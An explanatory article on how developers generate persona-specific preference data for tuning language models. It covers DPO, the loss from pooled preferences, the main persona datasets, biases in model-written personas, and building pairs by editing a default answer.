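# Generating Persona-Specific Preference Data for Tuning Language Models

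## What is persona-specific preference data, and why generate it?

Developers use persona-specific preference data to train language models whose answers vary with the person asking. Each record contains a question, two answers, a persona, and a label showing which answer the person described would prefer. The persona is a written description of a person, such as their demographics, values, and tastes. Language models write most of this data because collecting enough judgements from real people is slow and expensive.

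Suppose two people ask an assistant, "How can I travel around Europe cheaply?" One is a retired nurse who walks with difficulty, and the other is a student who likes camping. One answer recommends off-season trains with few changes and a hotel with a lift near each station. Another recommends a tent, campsites outside the cities and overnight coaches. Both are sound advice on saving money, but the nurse has good reason to prefer the first and the student the second. A dataset that records only one "better answer" to the question can't represent both preferences.

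### How a model learns from pairs

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference tuning shifts these probabilities using preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ (w for winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for loser). In the usual procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the model itself writes both answers and a human labeller picks one.

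Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so the method needs a rule that connects the quality of an answer to the chance that someone picks it. The Bradley-Terry model is the common choice. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

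where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older way to use this model has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to estimate $r$, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the penalised problem always satisfies

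$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. What remains is a single loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of an answer. The loss is

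$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ preference pairs in the dataset. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that reference. Each training step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, and the step is larger for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

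### What pooled pairs lose

Most preference datasets pool their labellers' judgements. If the nurse and the student both judge the two travel answers, the pool contains one record with trains over tent and one with tent over trains. If $d$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ when trains are the chosen answer, the two records together contribute $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$ to the loss. This sum is smallest at $d = 0$, so the model learns neither person's preference.

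An uneven split is worse for the minority. With 60 labellers like the nurse and 40 like the student, the minimum moves to $d = \log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. Because $d$ already contains the factor $\beta$, this small value corresponds to a large change in the model's odds. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds that the model writes the train answer rather than the tent answer grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a modest majority among labellers becomes near-unanimity in the model. (This assumes that training fits the records exactly, which in practice it does not.) Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same proportions for a question of style: if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the tuned model will favour directness and poorly suit people who want caveats.

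Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalised the problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't given to the model, such as the labeller's identity. They proved that Bradley-Terry learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. This score depends on how many people prefer an answer, but not on how much is at stake for them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each gains 1 unit when the chatbot leaves out the grant, while each poorer student loses 10 (the units are invented). The average user is then 1.2 units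 worse off, yet the comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an analysis of DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that when groups differ systematically and nothing in the data identifies them, pairwise comparisons alone can be too little to separate their preferences. The data need some further structure, and a persona is one way to supply it. The record becomes $(p, x, y_w, y_l)$, with $p$ for the persona. Both models now read the persona along with the prompt, so the ratio becomes $\rho_p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p)$, and the loss becomes

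$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{persona}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho_p(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_p(y_l) \big)$$

Now $d$ can be positive for the nurse and negative for the student, and the two records no longer cancel.

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether describing the user at test time is enough without persona-specific training. It used DPO to tune two versions of a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on pooled pairs and the other on pairs with the persona joined to the prompt. Both versions received a persona at test time. A language model judge found the persona-trained version better suited to the persona in 46% of comparisons and the other version in 27%, with ties in the rest. The advantage was larger for personas with uncommon needs. In one case, the version trained on pooled pairs advised a sober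 user to hire a bartender. Larger models may well follow a stated persona better than this one did, so the size of the gap could differ for them.

Generating persona-specific preference data is part of pluralistic alignment, a wider field that treats human disagreement as something a model should represent. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, so the travel reply would cover both trains and tents. A steerable model faithfully reflects the perspective it is given. A distributional model matches a population, recommending tents about as often as that population would. Persona-specific data mostly helps make models steerable. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat personalization for individuals as related to these aims but separate, since a model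 can predict one user's preferences well and still misrepresent the population that user comes from. They also point out that a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes, so a change in its answer doesn't show that the new answer is faithful.

### Why builders generate the data

The best-known human dataset with personas attached is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed each one's background and values, and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening question of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The results support the worry about pooling, since among US participants even the best-liked of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown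 with three others.

PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, which comes to £10.50 each and nearly £16,000 in all, before any staff or computing costs. That is affordable, but it yields little data per person. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), whose *WikiPersonas* covers 50 famous people, count at most six preference pairs per PRISM participant and consider the dataset good for evaluation but too thin for training. That count is strict, because four rated answers to a single question already make six pairs. Still, those six pairs would all concern the same question, and a person's tastes outside a handful of topics remain unknown. Tang and colleagues generated 100 training pairs for every persona. At PRISM's pace, one participant would need about 19 hours to complete 100 conversations (a little less without the survey).

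Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's sample leans White, Western and educated and includes only English speakers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 65% of the participants are White and more than 40% are from the US or UK. Part of that imbalance is deliberate, since PRISM includes census-matched samples for those two countries. To get a broader sample, *PLURAL* starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, and uses language models to turn the answers of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries into roughly 500,000 preference pairs. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes human collection as difficult and time-consuming, and generates more than a million synthetic preferences instead.

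Both totals are far larger than PRISM's 68,371 rated answers, but PRISM's ratings come from people judging the answers themselves, while generated labels are a model's estimates of what someone matching a description would think. If those estimates are biased, generating more labels will repeat the bias.

### One model per persona, or one model that reads it

A developer can train a separate model on each persona's pairs, so the prompt doesn't need to include the persona. Usually only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model, is trained separately. Tang and colleagues trained adapters for ten of their personas. Each worked well for its own persona but was no use for the others on questions where people disagree. Agarwal and colleagues grouped people more broadly, tuning one model per country. In *Personalize Your LLM*, Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025) object that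 tuning for every user takes too many resources and that few users supply enough data for it.

The alternative to training a separate adapter for each persona is to train one model on everyone's pairs and give it a description of the persona with each question. Tang and colleagues found that such a model could serve personas that weren't in its training data, provided the description was accurate. Without a description, it did little better than the untuned baseline on questions where people disagree. Switching this model from the nurse to the student takes only a new description, while an adapter trained on the nurse's pairs doesn't help the student.

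The description of a user can take forms other than prose. Singh and colleagues' model takes a few of the user's earlier choices as input. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) pairs the language model with a small user model, with less than a tenth as many trainable weights, that learns a representation of each person from their feedback. A version of this method that received no explicit information about the user did better than ordinary DPO for 55% of users in a sample of 20 PRISM participants and for 73% in a sample of 70.

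### Four demands on the data, and who rejects them

Tang and colleagues set out four demands that realistic data should meet:

1. **Specificity**: different personas ask different questions.
2. **Diversity**: their preferences differ and often conflict.
3. **Cold start**: the builder knows nothing about the user when sampling the answers.
4. **On-policy**: both answers come from the model that is to be trained.

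Specificity is hard to combine with diversity, because two people can only disagree about answers to the same question. Tang and colleagues compromise by making half of each persona's questions unique to it and sharing the other half with personas chosen to differ from it on a topic such as diet or politics. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, reject specificity and draw questions and personas independently, because they fear that a model would otherwise learn to guess the person from the topic. For example, if only students asked about cheap travel in the training data, the model would recommend the student's tent to a nurse who asked about it.

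Preference data should include conflicting preferences, but the conflict is hard to capture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that even PRISM's candidate answers are too alike for models to learn some common differences in values.

A cold start is meant to be realistic, since a company gathering feedback does not yet know its new users, and to keep persona details from shaping an answer more than the question warrants. Several dataset builders nonetheless do not require a cold start. Castricato and colleagues show the persona to the model that writes the chosen answer, and Agarwal and colleagues give their generators each respondent's profile and survey answers.

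The requirement for on-policy data goes back to DPO, whose standard recipe samples both answers from the reference model. The loss adjusts the relative probability of two particular texts, so if the model would rarely write either, the adjustment may have little effect on what it does write. Castricato and colleagues nevertheless use GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them, so that the strength of the writing model does not vary and other researchers can reproduce the results. Agarwal and colleagues pick at random among three outside models to dilute the habits of any one. Even Tang and colleagues meet their own requirement only loosely, since they sampled answers from one version of the model Zephyr and began training from an earlier version. They saw similar trends in four other models that had written none of the answers, which suggests that on-policy data is desirable rather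 than essential.

Builders produce the answers in three main ways. Some take the default answer, which a model gives without any information about the user, and have a model edit it to suit the persona. Others use a persona prompt, which gives the model the persona before it answers and asks for an answer that fits. The third way is persona-blind generation, in which a model reasons out several kinds of answer without seeing any persona. A language model acting as a persona judge then chooses the answer it predicts the described person would prefer.

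## Where do the personas and questions come from, and whom do they represent?

The builder needs a set of personas and a set of questions before a model writes any answers, and both limit what a model tuned on the data can learn. If no persona resembles the retired nurse, good answers won't make up for her absence. Builders have taken personas from census records, web pages, the lives of celebrities, short lists of traits and opinion surveys. A language model always invents some of the details, but how many varies a lot between these sources.

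### Building the personas

Castricato and colleagues built *PERSONA* from a sample of individual records that the US Census Bureau publishes from its American Community Survey. Each record describes one anonymous respondent, so age, job and income stay together as they occur in real people. They did not use ordinary census tables because these mostly report one attribute at a time, and combining attributes at random would eventually produce implausible personas, such as an eight-year-old who earns over $150,000.

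They sampled attributes from these records, choosing ones that seldom clash, and assembled them into profiles. GPT-4 then rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. Next, they drew scores on five broad personality traits from published probabilities, and took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the open-ended details. This produced 1,586 personas with up to 33 attributes each. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is a Democrat, likes gardening and talks with her hands.

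The personas closely match the US population on the attributes that the census measures. The census doesn't cover religion or politics, so this woman's party must come from a later step, and her party probably shapes her view of a contentious answer more than her income does. GPT-4's consistency check could also bias the sample by removing combinations of attributes that are rare but real. The personas are all American, and Castricato and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may play them well because Americans are already over-represented in its training data. If so, the method could work less well for other populations.

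PersonaHub, a collection by Tao Ge and colleagues, draws its personas from web pages and needs no records of people. A model reads a page and infers what kind of person might have written it or want to read it. The web is large enough for this to yield a billion personas, by its builders' count, but nobody knows what population they represent. People who write little online, and whom few pages address, will be scarce. India has about a sixth of the world's people, yet Agarwal and colleagues found only about 1,300 personas related to the country when they searched PersonaHub.

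Tang and colleagues used celebrities as the personas in *WikiPersonas* so that anyone could check a preference label against what the person has said in public. With GPT-4's help, they chose 11 axes on which people differ, such as diet, politics and religion. GPT-4 then proposed up to five categories for each axis and a celebrity for each category. For diet, these included Halle Berry for the ketogenic diet and Gwyneth Paltrow for the gluten-free one. Choosing people from different categories builds disagreement into the data.

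Using celebrities makes the sample unrepresentative. The median age of the 50 people is 57, and all of them are at least moderately wealthy. On every axis most of them live in the United States, and the diet axis consists of five women in California. GPT-4 also got some facts wrong. It listed Ellen DeGeneres as a vegan after she had given up the diet, and it gave Millie Bobby Brown as its example of a child under 13, although she was 19 when OpenAI released that version of the model. Any fixed persona goes out of date as the person changes, but this is easier to notice with a celebrity.

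For the general question-answering part of *FSPO*, Singh and colleagues started from only three traits (age, location and gender) and generated 30 personas for each of the 50 combinations, or 1,500 in total. Every combination counts equally, however many real people it describes. That suits their aim of teaching a model to cope with variety, but the model can't learn from it how common a preference is. GPT-4o then extended each persona until it was detailed enough to determine the choices in the data. One finished persona is a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst who enjoys local cuisine, watches his budget and worries about the health effects of cooking methods. The model made up everything about him except his age, sex and location.

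Agarwal and colleagues invent the least about what a person values. *PLURAL* starts from survey answers that real people gave to trained interviewers between 2017 and 2022. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They chose the number 100 by simulation. For each of the 92 countries in the survey, they drew 10,000 samples at a range of sizes and looked for the smallest size at which 99% of samples came close to the national mix, meaning that moving fewer than 5% of the sample to other groups would have produced an exact match. That size was never more than 100.

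A sample of 100 can match a country on three attributes and still miss small groups. A religious minority making up 2% of the population has roughly a 13% chance of not appearing. The countries also count equally, so Iceland contributes as many respondents as India.

Whether any of these samples is representative depends on whom the finished model will serve. None of the five projects sampled users of AI assistants, the population a developer would usually care about. Following the general population instead can produce odd personas, such as a 10-year-old girl in *PERSONA* who is in the third grade and whose entry for politics is "Too young to have political views".

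### Choosing the questions

The dataset still gives that girl preferences on contentious questions. Castricato and colleagues started with 8,011 questions that people had asked in PRISM. They dropped any without a question mark or with fewer than five words, then had GPT-4 remove those unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868. They gave each persona a random 150 questions from a pool of 3,000 and another 50 from the remainder, which they held back to test how well a model handles new questions.

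Besides keeping topic and persona unlinked, the random draw provides plenty of contrast, since each question in the larger pool appears in the training pairs of about 53 different personas. But it also makes the pairings less realistic. The girl could easily draw a question about abortion law or pensions that she would never ask, and the dataset would still record a preference for her, even though her profile gives almost no basis for deciding which answer she would prefer.

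Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write both the personal questions and those shared within an axis, 100 of each. They checked a sample by hand, rating ten questions for each of ten celebrities on a scale from 1 (the person would definitely ask this) to 3 (not likely). The personal questions averaged 1.18 and the shared ones 1.52, so both sets were mostly plausible in the researchers' own judgment.

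Tang and colleagues' training results give some support to the worry behind *PERSONA*'s random draw. On personal questions, tuned models improved even when they were trained on a different celebrity's pairs or given no description of the person. Under the same conditions, they gained little on shared questions. Tang and colleagues infer that the personal questions and their preferred answers are correlated, so a model can often guess the right answer from the question alone. Some of the gain may have another cause, such as GPT-4 favouring certain kinds of answer whichever persona it is judging for. Either way, measuring success only on personal questions would overstate how well the model uses the persona.

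The correlation between personas and questions can be useful. Someone who asks about baby food probably has a baby, and an assistant that ignored this would be less helpful. The correlation causes trouble with exceptions, like the nurse who asks about cheap travel. Shared questions force the model to read the persona, while personal questions keep the data close to what people ask. *WikiPersonas* needs both kinds, as does any dataset meant for both training and testing.

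Singh and colleagues also use a mixture of questions. GPT-4o wrote global questions that anybody might ask and specific ones tied to a trait, such as retirement for an older person or breast cancer screening for a woman. This makes the questions more natural, but the link between group and topic comes from GPT-4o's idea of what older people or women want to know, not from any record of real requests.

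The two projects differ even more in subject matter than in method. For *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues threw out questions that wouldn't divide people. For *FSPO*, Singh and colleagues avoided political and moral questions and chose requests for recommendations, such as a podcast or a plan for the weekend. They did so because many PRISM questions are unlike what people normally ask an assistant, and because a model that exaggerates someone's taste in travel does less harm than one that exaggerates their politics. The precaution is reasonable, but it makes success on *FSPO*'s questions weak evidence of how well a model handles moral disagreement. *PERSONA* has the opposite gap, because its filter removes most of the everyday requests on which tastes differ harmlessly.

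*PLURAL* deals only with values, and its questions grow out of the survey. Agarwal and colleagues first put related survey items back into the 59 groups in which interviewers had asked them. They then sorted the groups by the kind of belief involved, using a distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach:

- **Prescriptive** beliefs concern what people ought to do, for example whether children should be obedient.
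- **Descriptive** beliefs concern how the world is, for example whether elections are fair.
- **Primitive** beliefs are matters of faith or identity, for example belief in God.

They kept 41 groups as prescriptive and dropped the other 18, reasoning that only prescriptive beliefs indicate what an assistant should recommend. The boundary is a matter of judgement. Two coders agreed on about 80% of the groups, and six of the 41 were included only after a second review. With this filter, the data reflect a devout respondent's faith only in her views about what people should do.

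For every respondent and every group, a model received the person's demographic profile, the survey questions and the answers, and wrote five realistic scenarios. For example, the model turned a question about fighting for one's country into a request for advice from a village mother in Zimbabwe, her household's only earner, who wonders what to do if the army calls her up. Five scenarios for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000 pairs, somewhat fewer than the published total. In a hand check of 50 examples, 98% were faithful to the respondent's survey answers. The scenarios occasionally contained errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

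This ties each question to an opinion someone actually expressed, but it also puts much of the persona into the question. In the same check, 78% of the examples mentioned explicit demographic details, so a model tuned on the data can learn who is asking from the question, without a separate description. Because the generating model writes each scenario for one respondent, two people who disagree will rarely face the same question. That matters little to Agarwal and colleagues, who tune one model per country, but it makes the data less suitable for teaching a single model to follow a persona.

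### How model-written profiles lean

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what happens as a model writes more of the persona. They compared four levels of detail:

1. Age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data with no model involved.
2. The same, plus measurable facts such as income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories.
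3. The same again, plus subjective details such as political affiliation and leisure, which the model wrote freely.
4. A free prose description that the model wrote from the basic census facts.

For the second and third levels, they followed the approach of Castricato and colleagues. They sampled 1,000 people per state and used six open models to write the extra detail, producing about a million personas. Then they had models answer multiple-choice questions as each persona, starting with how the persona would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections.

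The bare census personas came closest to the real results. Each addition of model-written detail moved the simulated vote to the left until, in one 2024 simulation, every state voted Democratic, whereas 31 states voted Republican in the real election. The same drift appeared when one model wrote the personas and a different one cast the votes, and prompting for neutrality made no substantial difference. Outside politics, personas with more detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There are no survey results to compare those answers with, but Li and colleagues also used 500 questions from Pew surveys of the US public, and the match with real opinion again depended on how they had made the personas.

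The bare personas didn't show the same Democratic landslide, so the added detail must be responsible, not just a bias in the voting models. The model writing the personas may create too many liberals, or it may describe ordinary people in a warm, thoughtful tone that a second model classifies as liberal. The prose became more positive as it got longer, which fits the second explanation. Li and colleagues tested votes and survey answers, so it is still unknown how far the lean carries over to preferences between two pieces of travel advice.

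A model's assumptions are easier to see when it has almost nothing to go on. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no items and asked each to describe the person, including their race, religion and politics. They used 826 completed questionnaires and repeated the exercise ten times. They also altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that the questionnaire associates with coldness and disregard for rules. The results for two of the models were:

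| Share of profiles | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| Agnostic | 84.7% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Conservative | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Female | 25.7% | 90.8% | 4.7% |
| Non-binary | 29.2% | 0.1% | 88.8% |

A questionnaire about personality can't reveal someone's race, so the first row almost entirely reflects what each model assumes. Both models produced almost no conservatives. Their gender biases went in opposite directions, so a builder who changes models may swap one bias for another. The figures hardly changed between repetitions, so generating more profiles won't correct them. The last column is the most worrying, because GPT-4o made the person non-binary nearly nine times out of ten when given a description of a cold rule-breaker. GPT-3.5 did not, but Amidei and colleagues found the same pattern in several models.

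Some of the skew may come from the inputs. GPT-4o had simulated the questionnaire answers for a group of students aged about 19, four-fifths of them women. That could explain why the profiles were young, but not why 99% were white. All five models date from 2024. Newer ones may lean differently, but the datasets described here mostly came from models of the same generation or older.

How much a model can skew a dataset's personas depends on which attributes the builders fixed in advance. Race and sex in *PERSONA* come from the census, so a model can't make 99% of its personas white, but it can still skew the open-ended fields. *FSPO* fixes only three traits. Singh and colleagues respond to the concern about stereotyping by noting that whenever a persona left a preference open, GPT-4o chose at random and added the choice to the description. But a model still wrote the starting personas and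 the options. Five of the personas they print as examples are an artist, a financial analyst, an environmental activist, a journalist and a travel blogger, and all five care about sustainability or ethical choices. They sound like well-off, environmentally conscious consumers, though five examples prove little.

Real respondents hold less agreeable views. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, *PLURAL* contains a preferred answer that argues for that view. Agarwal and colleagues include such views deliberately and let others decide what a model should do with them.

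### Survey answers against inferred personas

Agarwal and colleagues ran the only direct comparison between two of these sources. They put about 1,300 Indian personas from PersonaHub through the same steps as their survey respondents, using the same models to write the questions and answers. Then they tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 of the resulting pairs and another on 5,000 pairs from *PLURAL*'s Indian respondents.

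To score the two copies, they used GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers that rates 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Each copy answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated every answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The error, which is the average distance between the model's scores and India's, was 1.304 for the untuned model. Tuning on the PersonaHub pairs reduced it by 7.0%, to 1.213, and tuning on the same number of *PLURAL* pairs reduced it by 18.1%, to 1.069. Tuning on all of the roughly 18,000 Indian training pairs reduced it by 27.7%.

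The equal numbers rule out size as the reason *PLURAL* won, but the respondents' answers may not be the reason either, because the survey also supplied the questions. Its dilemmas about work, family and authority are closer to what GLOBE measures than the questions a model generates for a PersonaHub persona. A third copy, tuned on pairs for which a model saw the survey questions but had to guess the answers, would have helped separate the effect of the answers from that of the questions. The PersonaHub data may also have been at a disadvantage, because Agarwal and colleagues selected its personas by searching for the string "india", which also occurs in "Indiana", and they mention no step to remove personas from Indiana.

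The comparison covers one country and one base model, so it can show that the source of the personas can matter when the rest of the pipeline stays the same, but not how much it matters in general. *PLURAL* helped most in India among the five countries that Agarwal and colleagues tested, so its advantage over PersonaHub could be smaller elsewhere. The base model also makes a difference. When they tuned two Qwen models for Brazil, *PLURAL* cut the error by only 6 to 7%, and they did not try PersonaHub there. The advantage in India was 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, apparently from a single training run of each kind. GLOBE scores whole countries, so the test doesn't measure whether either set of pairs captures what any individual Indian would prefer.

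## How does editing a default answer produce a preference pair?

Once a builder has a persona and a question, they still need two answers and a label showing which is preferred. The builder has a model answer the question without knowing who asked, then rewrite its answer to suit the persona. The builder marks the rewrite as chosen and the draft as rejected. The idea comes from research on making assistants less harmful, where the model edited its answers to follow a written rule instead of a persona.

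### From revisions to preference pairs

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. One prompt was a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then told the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they told it to rewrite the answer based on this critique, and the new version advised against the break-in.

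Bai and colleagues sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing the instructions for each round at random from 16 written principles. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Harmlessness scores rose with every round while helpfulness scores fell, so an edit aimed at one quality also changed another. Skipping the critique made small models' revisions worse but hardly affected those of large models, whose critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

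Bai and colleagues trained a model to imitate the revisions, rather than using each revision and its worse original as a preference pair. The trained model then wrote two new answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was less harmful. Those judgements became the preference data. Critique and revision is still used to shape an assistant's own character. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a 405-billion-parameter model revises a smaller model's first answers under four different constitutions.

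Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) left out the second round of sampling and judging in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, published five months before *PERSONA*. Their method, Direct Principle Feedback, gives DPO the original answer as the rejected one and the revision as the chosen one. They argue that this also gives the builder more control over how the two answers differ than ranking a model's outputs does.

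They tested it on chatbots that must avoid a subject, a problem they named after the difficulty of not thinking about a pink elephant. For example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities might have instructions not to discuss American ones. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. For each pair, another model wrote conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentioned the forbidden member, then critiqued and rewrote the chatbot's last reply. Filters removed a conversation if the original reply didn't mention the forbidden subject or the revised reply still did.

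Before training, OpenHermes, a 13-billion-parameter model, mentioned the forbidden subject in 34% of test conversations, whether or not its instructions told it to avoid the subject. After training, it did so in 15% of conversations with that instruction, close to GPT-4's 13%, and still in 34% of those without it. The test subjects were new to the model, so it must have learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid particular subjects.

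Persona-specific data needs the same ability, except that the answer must suit a persona instead of avoiding a forbidden subject. The result is harder to check because software can detect whether a reply mentions Adidas, but no comparable test exists for whether it suits a retired nurse.

### How *PERSONA* builds a pair

In *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4, written $\pi$ here, for both answers:

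$$y_l \sim \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y_w \sim \pi(y \mid y_l, x, p, r)$$

The rejected answer $y_l$ is a draft that depends only on the question $x$. The chosen answer $y_w$ is a rewrite of that draft that also depends on the persona $p$ and a set of rewriting instructions $r$. Castricato and colleagues treat the draft as a stand-in for what suits a "representative" user.

Suppose GPT-4's default answer to "How can I travel around Europe cheaply?" is to book early, avoid the summer, take budget flights, stay in hostels and buy food in supermarkets. For the nurse, a critique might point out that many hostels have stairs and that budget flights often involve long walks through airports. The rewrite would keep the advice to book early and avoid the summer, but recommend trains with few changes and hotels with a lift near the station. For the student, the rewrite might keep the supermarkets and replace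 the hostels with campsites and the flights with overnight coaches. The dataset then gains two records:

| Persona | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | Off-season trains, hotels with lifts | Default answer |
| Student | Campsites, overnight coaches | Default answer |

Neither record compares the trains with the tent.

Castricato and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to rewrite the draft in two steps. First, GPT-4 reads the persona's profile and explains which parts of the draft would and wouldn't appeal to them. Then it uses this critique to revise the draft, with instructions to be subtle and not refer to the persona's exact attributes. The nurse's answer may recommend a hotel with a lift, but it shouldn't begin "As a retired nurse". Without this rule, a model in training could learn to identify the chosen answer mostly by such phrases rather than by the advice.

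Both prompts also call for short answers, using the same instructions for all 1,586 personas. The critique prompt describes the persona as someone who prefers short answers and will hate a long one, and the revision prompt requires fewer tokens than the original answer. A persona who would want a detailed itinerary still gets a shortened answer, which the dataset records as their preference.

Each persona has 200 questions, and each question produces one pair. Across 1,586 personas, that makes 317,200 pairs, split evenly between training and testing. Writing a draft, a critique and a revision for every pair would take about 950,000 calls to GPT-4, or about 640,000 if the builder reused each question's draft across personas. Labelling needs no further calls, because the order in which the two answers were written determines which one is preferred.

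### Why the 96% check is weak

The labels depend on the assumption that the persona would always prefer the rewrite. Castricato and colleagues tested this by having a model play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. If that rate holds across the dataset, the model would reverse the labels of about 12,700 pairs. If the model's choices are right, that is a low error rate for preference data.

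However, the evaluator was also GPT-4, so the check mostly measures whether GPT-4 agrees with itself. Suppose GPT-4 assumes that older people dislike booking by phone app. It would remove the apps from the nurse's answer and then, when playing the nurse, approve of their removal. A real nurse who books everything on her phone would disagree, but the check would miss this.

Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of 80 people playing 20 personas. The choices mostly matched, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is some evidence that GPT-4 interprets a profile much as people do. But the participants, like GPT-4, were guessing what a stranger would like from a description, and the personas they played were simpler than the full profiles.

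Even an independent evaluator might prefer the rewrite because it is a second draft, which may be better for any reader. To find out how much of the 96% is due to the persona, the builder would have to show the nurse's rewrite to a judge playing a different persona.

In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite fact-checking explanations for a described reader without changing the verdict. Three models then judged pairs of texts while playing that reader, seeing each pair in both orders. When a judge had a consistent preference, it favoured the rewrite over the original explanation about 98% of the time. The matched rewrite beat a rewrite for a different, randomly chosen reader only 75% of the time, and 83% of the time when the other reader was the least similar one.

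Fitting the persona therefore helped, but much of the near-perfect score against the original probably came from improvements that any reader would like. The same could be true of *PERSONA*'s 96%, although the task and models differ. The 75% also leaves out many close calls. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, changed its choice when the order of the texts changed in 37% of those comparisons. All the readers were simulated, so neither figure shows what real people would choose.

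### What editing gains

The main advantage of editing is that the two answers share most of their content. If a chosen answer differs from a rejected one in its advice, structure, tone and accuracy all at once, nothing in the pair shows which difference mattered. An edit can keep most of these the same, as in the nurse's pair, which differs mainly in the transport and the hotel.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, measured the benefit for general answer quality, without personas. They used 32,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to build several sets of pairs, including these three:

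- **Revision**: Llama wrote the rejected answer, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo revised it as little as possible to make the chosen one.
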